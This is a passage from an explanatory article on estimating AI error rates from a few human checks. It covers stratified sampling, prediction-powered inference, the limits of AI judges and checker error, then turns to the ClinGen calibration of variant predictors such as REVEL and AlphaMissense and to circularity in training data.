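The doubtful group's share is 4,000 out of 35,300, or 11%, so it gets about 45 of the 400 checks.

| How the auditor spends 400 checks | Checks in the doubtful group | Errors found, on average | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all outputs | 4 | 1.2 | 0.27 points |
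| Neyman allocation | 45 | 9.4 | 0.18 points |
| Only doubtful outputs | 400 | 80 | No estimate possible |

An auditor who wants to correct errors should therefore check only doubtful outputs, but will learn nothing about the error rate of the other 990,000. Even reviewing every doubtful output would leave 990 errors uncorrected.

When the groups are checked at different rates, the auditor has to weight each group's error rate by the group's size. Here the overall rate is 0.99 times the rate in the confident group plus 0.01 times the rate in the doubtful group. Without the weights, the auditor would divide 9.4 errors by 400 checks and get an error rate of 2.3%, nearly eight times the true figure.

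Neyman allocation still leaves a good deal of uncertainty in this example. The 355 checks in the confident group have a 70% chance of finding no errors. If they find none, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 0.85% on the group's error rate, which allows for about 8,400 errors. The auditor would then have a fair estimate for the doubtful group but only a loose limit for the confident group, which makes up 99% of the outputs.

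Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that the estimate stays valid even if the system's confidence is inaccurate. Confidence only sorts the outputs into groups, and the checks are drawn at random within each group. They tested this on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had answered 80.54% correctly. They treated the correct answers as unknown, revealed 200 of them, estimated the accuracy, and repeated this 5,000 times. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when each confidence group got the same number of checks, 2.46 when the checks were proportional to group size, and 2.41 with Neyman allocation. Simple random sampling would have given about 2.8 points, so grouping the outputs helped a little with the last two methods, but giving every group the same number of checks made the estimate less accurate than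 not grouping at all.

Neyman allocation also requires the auditor to know roughly how often the AI is wrong in each group, which the checks are meant to measure. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends proportional allocation as the default, because Neyman allocation can do much worse if the confidence signal is poor. Alternatively, the auditor can start with a few checks in every group and adjust the allocation as results come in. *TS-Neyman* proposes an algorithm for this.

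### Correcting an average with a few checks

Often the question is about the world rather than the AI system, such as what share of a million variants is pathogenic. Counting the AI's calls gives a precise answer that may be wrong, because the AI may make more errors in one direction than in the other. Using only the checked variants gives an unbiased answer with a wide margin of error.

Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average of the AI's predictions over all cases and subtract the average error that people found in the checked ones:

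corrected average = average prediction − average of (prediction − truth) in the checked cases

Suppose the AI calls 10% of the million variants pathogenic. Experts check 400 variants chosen at random and find 12 false positives and 4 false negatives. False positives raise the AI's percentage and false negatives lower it, so the sample suggests the percentage is too high by (12 − 4)/400, or 2 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 8%.

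The margin of error depends mainly on how much the AI's errors vary between checked cases. Each false positive counts as +1, each false negative as −1 and each correct call as 0. The variance is 16/400 − 0.02² = 0.0396, so the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.0396/400) ≈ 0.02, or ±2 points

The million predictions add almost nothing to the margin of error. If the experts had ignored the AI and just counted the pathogenic variants among the 400, they would have found 32. That also gives 8%, but with a variance of 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736 and a margin of ±2.7 points. To reach ±2 points without the AI, they would have needed about 740 checks.

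The method makes no assumption about how good the AI is. A poor predictor widens the margin but does not bias the result. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the formula for averages to survey sampling, where it is called the difference estimator. The method's guarantee holds only if the checked cases are a random sample of the cases in question and the AI has not learned from them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows on housing data that using the same cases for training and checking makes the margin too narrow, because the AI's errors on its training cases are unusually small.

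Poor predictions can widen the margin, so *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that sets how much the estimate relies on them. A weight of 1 gives the original method's estimate, and a weight of 0 gives the plain average of the checked cases. In the example, the best weight is about 0.7, which reduces the margin from ±2 to ±1.7 points.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the total but not individual calls. The geneticist can infer from 12 false positives in 400 checks that about 30,000 of the AI's 100,000 pathogenic calls are wrong. She can't tell which ones, so the corrected total doesn't help a patient with one of those variants.

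### The limits on what an AI judge can save

AI developers use the same correction when one model grades another. The grading model, or AI judge, marks a large number of answers as right or wrong, and people check a few of its marks. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much human checking this can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the correct ones, then human checks become more valuable by a factor of at most

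1/(1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.7, each expert check is worth at most about two checks made without the judge, however many answers the judge marks. The proof covers every unbiased method when marks are right-or-wrong and checks are chosen at random. The weighted form of prediction-powered inference reaches this limit when the AI's marks are plentiful. By the same formula, the 400 checks in the variant example, where ρ² is about 0.58, are worth at most about 950.

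The paper's main theorem is that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's marks are correct no more often than the answers of the model it grades. Such a judge can at best double the value of the human checks, hence the paper's subtitle, "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data".

The theorem is easier to understand by considering a judge that marks every answer as right. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, this judge will be correct 90% of the time, yet its marks carry no information. A judge that is correct less than 90% of the time may still catch some errors, but it can't separate right from wrong answers well enough to replace most of the checks. High agreement alone therefore proves little. A judge that approved 90% of the answers at random would be right 82% of the time and save no checks.

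The factor of two does not hold if grading is much easier than answering, or if developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the cap for prediction-powered inference rises to four. The variant example is such a case, because the AI is wrong about 4% of the variants, while calling every variant benign would be wrong about 8%. Dorner and colleagues also note that stratified sampling might somewhat exceed their limit, though in their tests on leading models it rarely added more than another factor of two over ordinary stratified sampling.

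In their experiments, the savings were mostly smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the savings factor stayed below two when judges gave right-or-wrong marks, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting judges give probabilities instead raised the factor, to slightly above two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge.

Newer models have not removed the problem. Choi and colleagues had each of eight models grade the other seven and calculated how many human checks each grader would save. Only 6 of the 56 pairs saved any on the text questions, and none did on questions with images. With the best pair, each human check was worth 1.45 checks made without a grader. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5 correctly 84% of the time, but auditors using its grades would have needed four times as many human checks as auditors without them.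 This can happen because their method uses the human checks only to measure how often the grader errs. Prediction-powered inference with a well-chosen weight also uses the checks directly, so in large samples it does no worse than the checks alone.

Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, predictions help only if their correlation with the truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checked cases. That threshold is 0.05 for 400 checks but 0.35 for 10. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) found that with 40 or fewer human labels, choosing the weight from the same data made the reported margins too narrow. An auditor also can't safely apply a correction from one model to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge may have different error rates on different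 models' answers, which makes comparisons between models more fragile than a single estimate.

### Getting more from scarce experts

Another way to save effort is to ask experts easier questions. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider problems that no single specialist can solve. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has, but may be able to rule out heart disease. Their method, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, estimates an AI system's accuracy from such answers.

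Each question has K possible answers, each belonging to one specialist's field. The organisers choose a specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in that field. A "yes" settles the question. A "no" rules out one option, and the organisers then check whether the AI chose it. Because the specialist was chosen at random, a wrong AI answer matches the ruled-out option with probability 1/(K − 1), so the AI's error rate is K − 1 times the rate at which it chooses ruled-out options. If there are four options and the AI chose the ruled-out one in 5% of "no" cases, its error rate is 15% and its accuracy is 85%.

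A "no" carries less information than a full answer. To match the precision of one full answer, the organisers need 1 + (K − 2)/A partial ones, where A is the AI's accuracy. That is 3.4 partial answers with four options and 85% accuracy, but 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy. The method therefore works best with few options and an accurate AI, or as a supplement to some full answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, adding partial answers to 300 full ones reduced the standard error from 2.4 to 1.8 points.

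No specialists took part in these tests. Yin and colleagues generated the partial answers from the answer keys, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show that specialists can rule out options reliably. The formula would multiply any mistakes specialists made. If they wrongly ruled out the correct answer often enough to raise the rate of ruled-out choices by 1 percentage point, the estimated error rate would rise by 3 points with four options and by 15 with sixteen. The method also adds nothing when the only options are pathogenic and benign, since ruling out one leaves the other. It would suit a question such as which of several organ systems a patient's disease affects.

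*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) instead aims to choose better cases for people to check when estimating how closely an AI judge's scores agree with human scores. The program first measures how well the judge agrees with several other AI models across the whole collection, which requires no human scoring. It then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one in which this agreement is closest to the overall figure. People score only that subset.

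The researchers tested Metric Match with five models and 15 sets of human ratings, including ratings of medical texts. Compared with random choice, it reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% and the number of human ratings needed by 32.5%. In one medical example, it required 25 ratings instead of 50, saving $1,041.67 in expert fees.

Averaged over 40 trials, Metric Match beat random choice in 84% of comparisons, but in individual trials it won only 53.8% of the time. An organisation that runs one audit would therefore have only a slightly better than even chance of getting a better answer than random choice would give. The method also lacks random sampling's guarantee of an unbiased estimate. It relies on the assumption that a subset typical of agreement among AI models is also typical of agreement between the judge and people, and Unell and colleagues suspect that this assumption failed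 in the cases where their method did worse. They add that reliability in this sense is not the same as accuracy.

### When the checked cases are not random

If an auditor checks 400 of a million outputs, the results alone are compatible with an error rate anywhere from almost zero to almost 100%, because the other 999,600 outputs could all be right or all be wrong. Choi and colleagues derive such limits formally. Choosing the 400 at random makes the extreme cases implausible, and all the margins of error above depend on that random choice.

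Checks are often non-random because people usually check outputs for reasons other than measuring accuracy. Doctors order tests for patients who seem ill, and banks learn whether a borrower repays only if they grant the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that when past decisions determine which outcomes people observe, the data can leave out whole groups. ClinVar's labels have the same weakness.

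Statisticians can correct for some kinds of selection. Suppose half of an AI's outputs concern familiar genes, with 1% errors, and half concern unfamiliar genes, with 9% errors. The true error rate is 5%. If experts check 360 familiar cases and 40 unfamiliar ones, they will find about 7 errors, an apparent rate of 1.8%. Since an unfamiliar case was nine times less likely to be checked, the statistician can count each one nine times, which brings the estimate back to 5%. The margin of error is then about ±4.5 points, compared with ±2.1 for 400 random checks, because the 40 unfamiliar cases carry half the weight in the estimate.

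The correction fails if nobody checks unfamiliar cases. The experts would then estimate an error rate of 1%, with a margin of ±1 point after 400 checks and ±0.1 after 40,000. The extra checks would make them more certain of a figure that is wrong by a factor of five. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) describes a program that recognises items of clothing in photographs. Its users wanted to know how well it would do on images rotated by 20 degrees. Under the paper's assumption about how much the rotation could change performance, no number of checks on upright images could reach the target precision, but checks on a mixture of upright and rotated images could. Similarly, checks on protein-coding variants cannot by themselves establish how accurate the Atlas is elsewhere in the genome.

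Selection is hardest to correct when it depends on the unknown answer. A laboratory may be more likely to study a variant because its carriers became ill, and carriers of pathogenic variants become ill more often. Counting cases separately by gene or variant type does not remove this bias, because the pathogenic variants in each group are still more likely to be checked. Song and colleagues simulated such selection and found that every method they tried gave biased results, including the plain average of the checked cases. They advise researchers to justify their assumptions by how the cases were chosen, not by statistical tests, because the data usually contain no sign of the problem.

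### When the checkers make mistakes

The calculations so far assume the checker's verdict is always correct, but a checker can miss errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that in drug trials, a report of no side effects means little unless the researchers looked for them thoroughly. If a checker notices only a share s of the errors, the rule of three's limit rises from 3/n to 3/(s × n). If the checker catches 65% of errors, 300 clean checks give a limit of about 1.5% instead of 1%.

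Checkers can be much worse than that. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* examines 30 reviewers who judged whether medical treatment had harmed patients. A statistical model estimated that they recognised 65% of the true cases on average, but individual reviewers ranged from 5.6% to 93.1%. If a checker as weak as the lowest of these found no errors in 300 checks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 18%.

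False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 0.3% of outputs are wrong, and a checker catches 65% of these but also rejects 1% of the correct outputs. The checker will report an error rate of 1.2%, four times the true one, and most of the reported errors will be false alarms. An auditor who knows both of the checker's error rates can correct the figure:

true error rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (share of errors caught − false alarm rate)

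The corrected figure depends heavily on the assumed false alarm rate. If the auditor assumes 0.5% when the true rate is 1%, the figure comes out at 1.1% instead of 0.3%.

Having several people check the same case helps if they make different mistakes. In the study of reviewers, the probability that a patient had been harmed was above 99% if at least 14 of the 30 reviewers rated the patient as harmed, and below 1% if nine or fewer did. Few projects can get 30 reviews per case. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) describes a way to correct an estimate using several imperfect labels per case, without assuming that any one of them is right.

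Adding more checkers helps much less if they all make the same mistakes, and least of all if the AI makes those mistakes too. In the earlier example, experts found 12 false positives and 4 false negatives among 400 variants. Suppose the experts had seen the AI's answers first and had accepted 6 of the 12 false positives. The correction would shrink from 2 percentage points to 0.5, and the estimated share of pathogenic variants would be 9.5% instead of 8%. The margin would also shrink from ±2 points to ±1.5, because the experts would agree with the AI more often. With four times as many checks by the same experts, the margin would be less than ±0.8 points, and the range around 9.5% would no longer include the true figure.

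## Calibrating AI scores against a few checked variants

REVEL gives each missense variant a score between 0 and 1. Before a laboratory can count the score as evidence, geneticists have to calibrate it on control variants, which laboratories have already classified. These controls are not a random sample, so the margins of error from sampling theory don't apply to them directly. One large difference is that pathogenic variants make up a far larger share of the classified variants than of the rest. The method that ClinGen recommends, which Pejaver and colleagues published in 2022, corrects for this difference.

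### Choosing the control variants

Pejaver and colleagues started from the ClinVar file of December 2019 and filtered it in steps:

| Step | Variants left |
|---|---|
| Full file | 503,332 |
| Keep missense variants with at least one star and a settled classification | about 39,000 |
| Drop genes in which ClinVar listed only benign variants | 24,941 |
| Drop variants that developers had used to train the predictors | 11,970 |
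| Drop variants with a population frequency of 1% or more, and one further predictor's training variants | 11,834 |

Filtering left only 2.4% of the file. Excluding the training variants removed more than half of the missense variants remaining at that point, but a predictor would look too accurate if tested on variants it had learned from. The final set contains 5,705 pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants and 6,129 benign or likely benign ones across 1,914 genes.

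### Estimating the prior from unlabelled variants

In this set, 48% of the variants are pathogenic, but that figure can't serve as the prior because it reflects which variants laboratories test and submit. Pejaver and colleagues instead estimated the prior from 363,894 rare missense variants in disease genes, taken from the population catalogue gnomAD. None had an entry in ClinVar, so nobody knew which were pathogenic.

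They used an algorithm called DistCurve, which looks for unlabelled variants that resemble known pathogenic ones:

1. Neural networks reduce the features of each variant, such as how evolution has conserved its position, to a single number.
2. The algorithm picks a known pathogenic variant at random, finds the unlabelled variant with the closest number, records the distance between them and removes the unlabelled variant.
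3. It repeats this many times. The distances stay small as long as there are pathogenic variants left among the unlabelled ones, and rise sharply once they run out.
4. The share of unlabelled variants removed by that point is the estimated prior.

The result was 4.41%, less than half of the 10% that Tavtigian and colleagues had assumed for variants found in clinical testing. The estimate depends on known and unknown pathogenic variants being similar. If laboratories have mostly recognised the obvious pathogenic variants, subtler ones will have no close match among the known ones, and the estimate will be too low.

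With a lower prior, evidence has to be stronger to reach the same certainty. Pejaver and colleagues kept the points scale but raised the likelihood ratios, so that 6 points still give a 90% probability:

| Strength | Points | Likelihood ratio at a 10% prior | Likelihood ratio at a 4.41% prior | Probability from this evidence alone at a 4.41% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 | 2.41 | 10% |
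| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 | 5.79 | 21% |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 61% |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 | 1,124 | 98% |

The choice of prior affects how much evidence a predictor can supply. In *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, Rastogi, Chung and colleagues (2025) calibrated 60 predictors at five priors between 2% and 10%. Lower priors always weakened the evidence for both pathogenic and benign classifications.

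### The likelihood ratio in a sliding window

A single likelihood ratio for all the variants above a cut-off averages over very different scores, so it overstates the evidence for variants just above the cut-off and understates it for those with the highest scores. Pejaver and colleagues tried this simple calibration and rejected it.

They calculated a separate ratio at each score, using only control variants with similar scores:

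likelihood ratio at score s = share of pathogenic controls with scores near s / share of benign controls with scores near s

"Near" means within a window that slides along the scale. The window widens until it holds at least 100 control variants and at least 3% of the unlabelled gnomAD variants.

To get a probability, they also had to correct for the surplus of pathogenic variants among the controls. They did this by counting each benign control about 20 times, which brings the share of pathogenic variants down from 48% to 4.41%. Suppose a window contains 97 pathogenic controls and 3 benign ones. The raw share of pathogenic variants is 97%, but the corrected probability is

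97 / (97 + 3 × 20.2) ≈ 62%

This is just enough for strong evidence.

With so few benign variants in the window, chance can change the result considerably. With 5 benign controls and 95 pathogenic ones, the probability would have been 48%. To reduce the risk of setting a threshold on a chance result, Pejaver and colleagues redrew the control set at random 10,000 times and calculated a lower 95% confidence bound for the ratio at each score. The threshold for a tier is the lowest score at which the bound is high enough both there and at every higher score. Benign thresholds work the same way in the other direction.

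### One REVEL score from start to finish

For REVEL, the procedure gave these bands:

| REVEL score | Evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.932 or higher | Strong, pathogenic | 4 |
| 0.773 to 0.931 | Moderate, pathogenic | 2 |
| 0.644 to 0.772 | Supporting, pathogenic | 1 |
| 0.291 to 0.643 | None | 0 |
| 0.184 to 0.290 | Supporting, benign | −1 |
| 0.017 to 0.183 | Moderate, benign | −2 |
| 0.016 or lower | Strong or better, benign | −4 or lower |

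A missense variant with a REVEL score of 0.95 falls in the top band, so its likelihood ratio is at least 33.5. A prior of 4.41% means odds of 0.0441/0.9559, or 0.046. Multiplying these odds by 33.5 gives 1.55, which is a 61% probability that the variant is pathogenic. At this minimum ratio, about four in ten variants with this evidence would be benign.

The variant has 4 points and remains a VUS. If the laboratory also has an independent moderate finding, such as evidence from a family, the odds of pathogenicity rise to 1.55 × 5.79 ≈ 9, a probability of 90%. The variant then has 6 points and is classified as likely pathogenic.

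As with point totals, the probability depends on the prior. With a prior of 10%, it would be 79%. Across all protein-coding genes, including those with no known link to disease, the prior is only about 1%, according to *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* (Stenton, Pejaver and colleagues, 2024). With that prior, the probability would be 25%, even if the predictor worked equally well in those genes. ClinGen's instructions therefore restrict the method to genes in which missense variants are known to cause disease.

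### How the thresholds did on later variants

Pejaver and colleagues tested the thresholds on 9,114 missense variants added to ClinVar during 2020, after the file used for calibration. BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4 were the only four of the 13 calibrated predictors that could supply strong pathogenic evidence. On the new variants, their likelihood ratios in the strong band were between 39 and 57, above the required 33.5. In the moderate band, only PhyloP fell short, with 5.70 against a required 5.79, and every benign band passed.

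ClinGen recommends these four predictors for general use because they can also provide moderate evidence that a variant is benign. Several team members disclosed that they had helped develop some of the predictors they tested.

Most predictors also gave no evidence either way for 26% to 50% of the unlabelled gnomAD variants, including some they had not scored. The four recommended predictors placed 1.4–1.7% of these variants in the strong pathogenic band. A share well above the 4.41% prior would have been a sign of too many false alarms.

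Some laboratories still worried that the predictors would assign strong evidence too often. Stenton and colleagues checked the genomes of 300 people with suspected rare diseases. The median patient had about 75 rare missense variants in disease genes, of which one had strong evidence of being pathogenic, three to five had moderate evidence, and more than half had evidence of being benign. Among the variants with strong evidence that were already in ClinVar, 12–29% were listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, depending on the predictor, and 7–10% as benign or likely benign. The rest were uncertain or disputed. The calibration therefore gives doctors few strong results per patient, but most of those results are for variants whose true status is unsettled.

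### Why developers' cut-offs failed

Before 2022, many laboratories used the cut-offs that came with a predictor. Pejaver and colleagues tested three of the most popular predictors at these cut-offs:

| Predictor | Developers' cut-off | Likelihood ratio at the cut-off | Share of gnomAD variants flagged as damaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50.4% |
| PolyPhen-2 | 0.902 | 1.99 | 29.3% |
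| CADD | 20 | 0.16 | 65.1% |

None of the cut-offs that developers recommended reached the likelihood ratio of 2.41 needed for even supporting evidence that a variant is pathogenic. A ratio below 1 favours a benign classification, and CADD's cut-off of 20 fell within the range of scores that indicate a benign variant. Scores close to 20 were about six times more common among benign controls than among pathogenic ones, yet laboratories that followed the developers' advice treated them as evidence of harm.

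CADD flagged 65.1% of the gnomAD variants. If 4.41% of the variants are pathogenic, then even if CADD caught every one of those, 93% of its flags were wrong. Higher CADD scores still count as evidence of pathogenicity, supporting from 25.3 and moderate from 28.1.

Some laboratories tried to make up for weak predictors by requiring several to agree. Pejaver and colleagues tested every combination of these three predictors at the developers' cut-offs, and none met the threshold for supporting evidence.

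### AlphaMissense and other newer predictors

The predictors in the 2022 calibration were mostly older programs. *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification* (Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method and data to three newer ones. AlphaMissense, from Google DeepMind, and ESM1b both use protein language models, which learn where different amino acids fit from large numbers of protein sequences. VARITY learns from classified variants.

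All three could supply strong evidence that a variant is pathogenic, but only at much stricter cut-offs than their developers had proposed. AlphaMissense's developers call a variant "likely pathogenic" from a score of 0.564. After calibration, that score counts as no evidence, as does any score from 0.170 to 0.791. Supporting evidence starts at 0.792 and strong evidence at 0.990. ESM1b's proposed cut-off also fell in its no-evidence range.

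Bergquist and colleagues also object to the label "likely pathogenic." AlphaMissense's developers announced that the model classified 32% of all possible missense variants this way, but in clinical use the term describes a conclusion based on several kinds of evidence. In the unlabelled gnomAD set, calibrated AlphaMissense scores provided pathogenic evidence of any strength for 12.5% of variants, close to REVEL's 13.3%.

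The newer programs were modestly better at best. AlphaMissense and VARITY had higher likelihood ratios in the strong band than the four older programs, but the band contained few variants, so the difference may be due to chance. No variant in the 2020 test set had an ESM1b score extreme enough to count as strong, so that threshold remains untested.

A fourth program, EVE, appeared to reach moderate evidence, but it had no scores for about half of the benign controls, and the genes without scores had an unusual ratio of pathogenic to benign variants. Because of these gaps, Bergquist and colleagues could not tell whether its thresholds would hold elsewhere and did not recommend it.

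They also added a 3-point band for the draft version 4 rules. A REVEL score of 0.90, which counted as moderate evidence in 2022, now earns 3 points. Some of the older predictors missed the required ratio for this band when tested on the later variants.

### Averages that hide differences between genes

A calibration that pools all disease genes can be right on average but wrong for a particular gene. *Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance* (2024) examined REVEL and BayesDel separately in 3,668 genes. Only about 10% of the score bands in individual genes had enough control variants to test. In about 70% of those, the predictor made more errors than the genome-wide calibration implied. About 22% of the uncertain missense variants in the genes studied had scores in such bands.

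*REVELations*, by Pew, Boyle and colleagues, investigated the cause of one of these failures in *MSH2*, a gene linked to hereditary bowel cancer. REVEL and BayesDel predicted on average that only 1.9% of the gene's possible missense variants were benign, while other predictors put the figure at 33.6%. The variants in the larger benign group were about as common in patients as in healthy people, which suggests that the other predictors were right.

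REVEL and BayesDel are meta-predictors, which combine the scores of other programs. FATHMM, the component with the most weight in both, gave scores that leaned towards harmful for 94% of the variants in *MSH2* and 65% of those in the breast cancer gene *BRCA1*, but for only 12% in *ATM* and 22% in *CHEK2*, two other cancer genes. A laboratory that ran both meta-predictors on an *MSH2* variant would have seen them agree, largely because they shared this faulty component.

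### Calibrating by gene

The obvious remedy is to calibrate the scores separately for each gene. Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026) did this for REVEL, AlphaMissense and MutPred2 in *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*.

The researchers first used DistCurve to estimate the prior probability that a variant is pathogenic in each of 648 genes. The priors ranged from almost 0% to 32.2%, with a median of 5%. A likelihood ratio of 33.5 raises a prior of 32.2% to a probability of 94%, but raises a prior of 0.5% to only 14%. The estimated priors are uncertain. For many genes they differed markedly from other methods' estimates, and there is no accepted standard to check them against.

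Most genes have too few control variants for a sliding window, so Chen and colleagues compared 11 ways of turning scores into probabilities. In simulations with known answers, curves with few parameters did best when controls were scarce, and more flexible neural networks did best when there were more. They accepted a calibration if its average error was at most one evidence point. By that standard, they could calibrate at least one predictor for 132 genes, about 3% of disease genes. These genes are heavily tested, with a median of 565 uncertain missense variants each, compared with 28 in a typical disease gene.

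The improvement was clearest for *MSH2*. REVEL's genome-wide thresholds gave evidence in the right direction for 53% of the gene's control variants, and gene-specific thresholds raised that to 93%. This comparison favours the new thresholds because Chen and colleagues set them using the same ClinVar release that both figures come from.

Over all the genes, they compared how closely the likelihood ratio in each score band matched the ratio that the band was supposed to have:

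| Predictor | Genes calibrated | Gene-specific better | Tied | Genome-wide better | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEL | 101 | 65 | 10 | 26 | 0.00003 |
| MutPred2 | 105 | 51 | 20 | 34 | 0.041 |
| AlphaMissense | 98 | 47 | 17 | 34 | 0.091 |

The improvement for AlphaMissense was not statistically significant. Gene-specific thresholds also let REVEL supply evidence for 76% of all possible missense variants in these genes, up from 64%. Much of the gain was in benign evidence. For 42% of the pathogenic controls, the evidence became weaker because the new thresholds were stricter.

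### Calibrating by protein domain

For the other 97% of disease genes, Chen and colleagues pooled control variants from similar domains in different proteins. A domain is a section of a protein with its own structure. The team grouped 11,565 domains by the spread of a predictor's scores for all possible missense variants. This step needs no classified variants, so it works for little-studied genes. For REVEL, it produced 98 groups, 78 of which had enough controls to calibrate.

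Setting separate thresholds for different groups of protein domains can help with a gene such as *COL12A1*. Its protein contains fibronectin domains, which belong to a group where REVEL scores tend to be low, and collagen domains, which belong to a group where they tend to be high. The fibronectin group had 789 benign and 178 pathogenic controls, while the collagen group had 163 benign and 740 pathogenic. A single set of thresholds doesn't fit either group. Separate thresholds for the collagen group reduced the number of possible variants without any evidence from 7,707 to 1,445.

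With REVEL, pooling by domain raised the share of benign controls that received benign evidence by 8.5 percentage points, but lowered the share of pathogenic controls that received pathogenic evidence by 11.4 points. Another 3.2% of the pathogenic controls now received benign evidence. About half of all possible missense variants in these genes lie outside any known domain, and Chen and colleagues had to put them all into one group. Where a gene had enough controls for both methods, calibrating on that gene alone usually worked better than pooling.

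### Settled variants are easier than unsettled ones

Correcting the prior adjusts for the surplus of pathogenic variants among the controls. It doesn't adjust for how difficult the variants are.

Suppose a predictor gives high scores to 60% of pathogenic controls and 2% of benign controls, a likelihood ratio of 30. If the unclassified benign variants are less obviously benign than the controls, the predictor may give high scores to 6% of them. The true ratio for unclassified variants is then 10, assuming the 60% rate still holds for the pathogenic ones. Testing more controls of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

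Rastogi and colleagues found several signs that the easier variants are overrepresented in such tests. Every predictor they compared did better on pathogenic variants from ClinVar than on those from the Human Gene Mutation Database (HGMD), which collects variants from research papers. HGMD contains more false entries, which explains part of the gap, but ClinVar's variants may also be easier to judge. Of 26 predictors, 23 did better on the variants that all of them could score than on the full set. Nearly all did better on ClinVar variants with two or more stars, and some made no ranking errors on these, though there were only 47 such variants.

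Stenton and colleagues acknowledge that the variants used to set the ClinGen thresholds may not represent those that laboratories have yet to classify. The same concern applies to Chen and colleagues' 132 genes, since a gene qualifies only if laboratories have already settled many of its variants.

### Circularity from training data

Circularity means testing a predictor on answers that it was trained on or helped to produce. This makes the predictor look more accurate than it is, and calibration then converts the inflated accuracy into evidence points.

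In the simplest case, the test set contains variants from the predictor's training set. The overlap can also be indirect. CADD never used clinical labels itself, but *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification* counts it among the predictors trained on them because one of its inputs, PolyPhen-2, did use them. AlphaMissense is in an intermediate group because it did not train on clinical labels but used the frequency of variants in human populations as a rough guide to which ones are harmless.

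Pejaver and colleagues dealt with this overlap by removing known training variants, including those used to train the programs inside BayesDel and REVEL. This works only if developers publish their training data. Kayaalp, Çil and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence*, had to leave 14 predictors out of their comparisons because the data were unavailable. Removing exact matches may not be enough. If a predictor has learned that one change at a position is harmful, it has an advantage in scoring any other change there. *Guidelines for releasing a variant effect predictor* therefore advises developers to also exclude other variants at the same positions.

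Another remedy is to test on variants that laboratories classified after the predictor was finished. Rastogi and colleagues ran such a test as part of CAGI, a recurring contest in which teams submit predictions before the answers are known. Submissions closed in October 2021, and the organisers then collected 10,456 variants that entered ClinVar or HGMD between November 2021 and April 2023. They excluded any variant in the same codon (the three letters that specify one amino acid) as a variant already classified.

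They scored each predictor by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen pathogenic variant above a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AlphaMissense and VARITY both reached 0.88. ClinPred and MetaRNN, two meta-predictors that also use population frequency, reached 0.92, but they did worse when the benign variants were very rare, which is when doctors most need help. Late entry into the databases also does not guarantee that a variant's classification was unknown, because researchers may have published on it years earlier.

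### Learning the gene instead of the variant

A predictor can score well on new variants just from the genes they are in, because in some genes most of the classified variants are pathogenic, and in others most are benign. Rastogi and colleagues built a deliberately crude program that gave every variant in a gene the same score, the share of that gene's earlier classified variants that were pathogenic. It used no other information about the variants, yet its AUROC was 0.74, about as good as that of the best measure of evolutionary conservation.

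Such a program is useless to a doctor who already suspects a gene and wants to know whether a particular variant in it is harmful. To see how much real predictors relied on this shortcut, Rastogi and colleagues made a smaller test set of 2,140 variants from 504 genes, with equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants in each gene. Many meta-predictors did worse on it, but predictors not trained on clinical labels, including AlphaMissense and ESM1b, did not.

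The balanced test has its own bias because it removes real differences between genes along with the artificial ones. Some genes tolerate changes better than others, so it is partly valid for a predictor to use this fact. Balancing also discards four-fifths of the variants.

The problem extends beyond missense variants. Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026), in *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, evaluated large AI models that score variants across the whole genome. They found that the models' reported accuracy was inflated because pathogenic variants are more common in some genomic contexts than in others. Part of a model's measured accuracy could come from recognising the kind of region a variant is in.

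### Labels that predictors helped to set

Circularity is hardest to remove when laboratories use a predictor to classify variants and researchers then test the predictor on those classifications. Özçelik, Kayaalp and Çil, in *From uncertain variants to functional evidence*, describe how this can become a loop in which predictions contribute to classifications, the classifications become training data, and new predictors learn partly from earlier ones.

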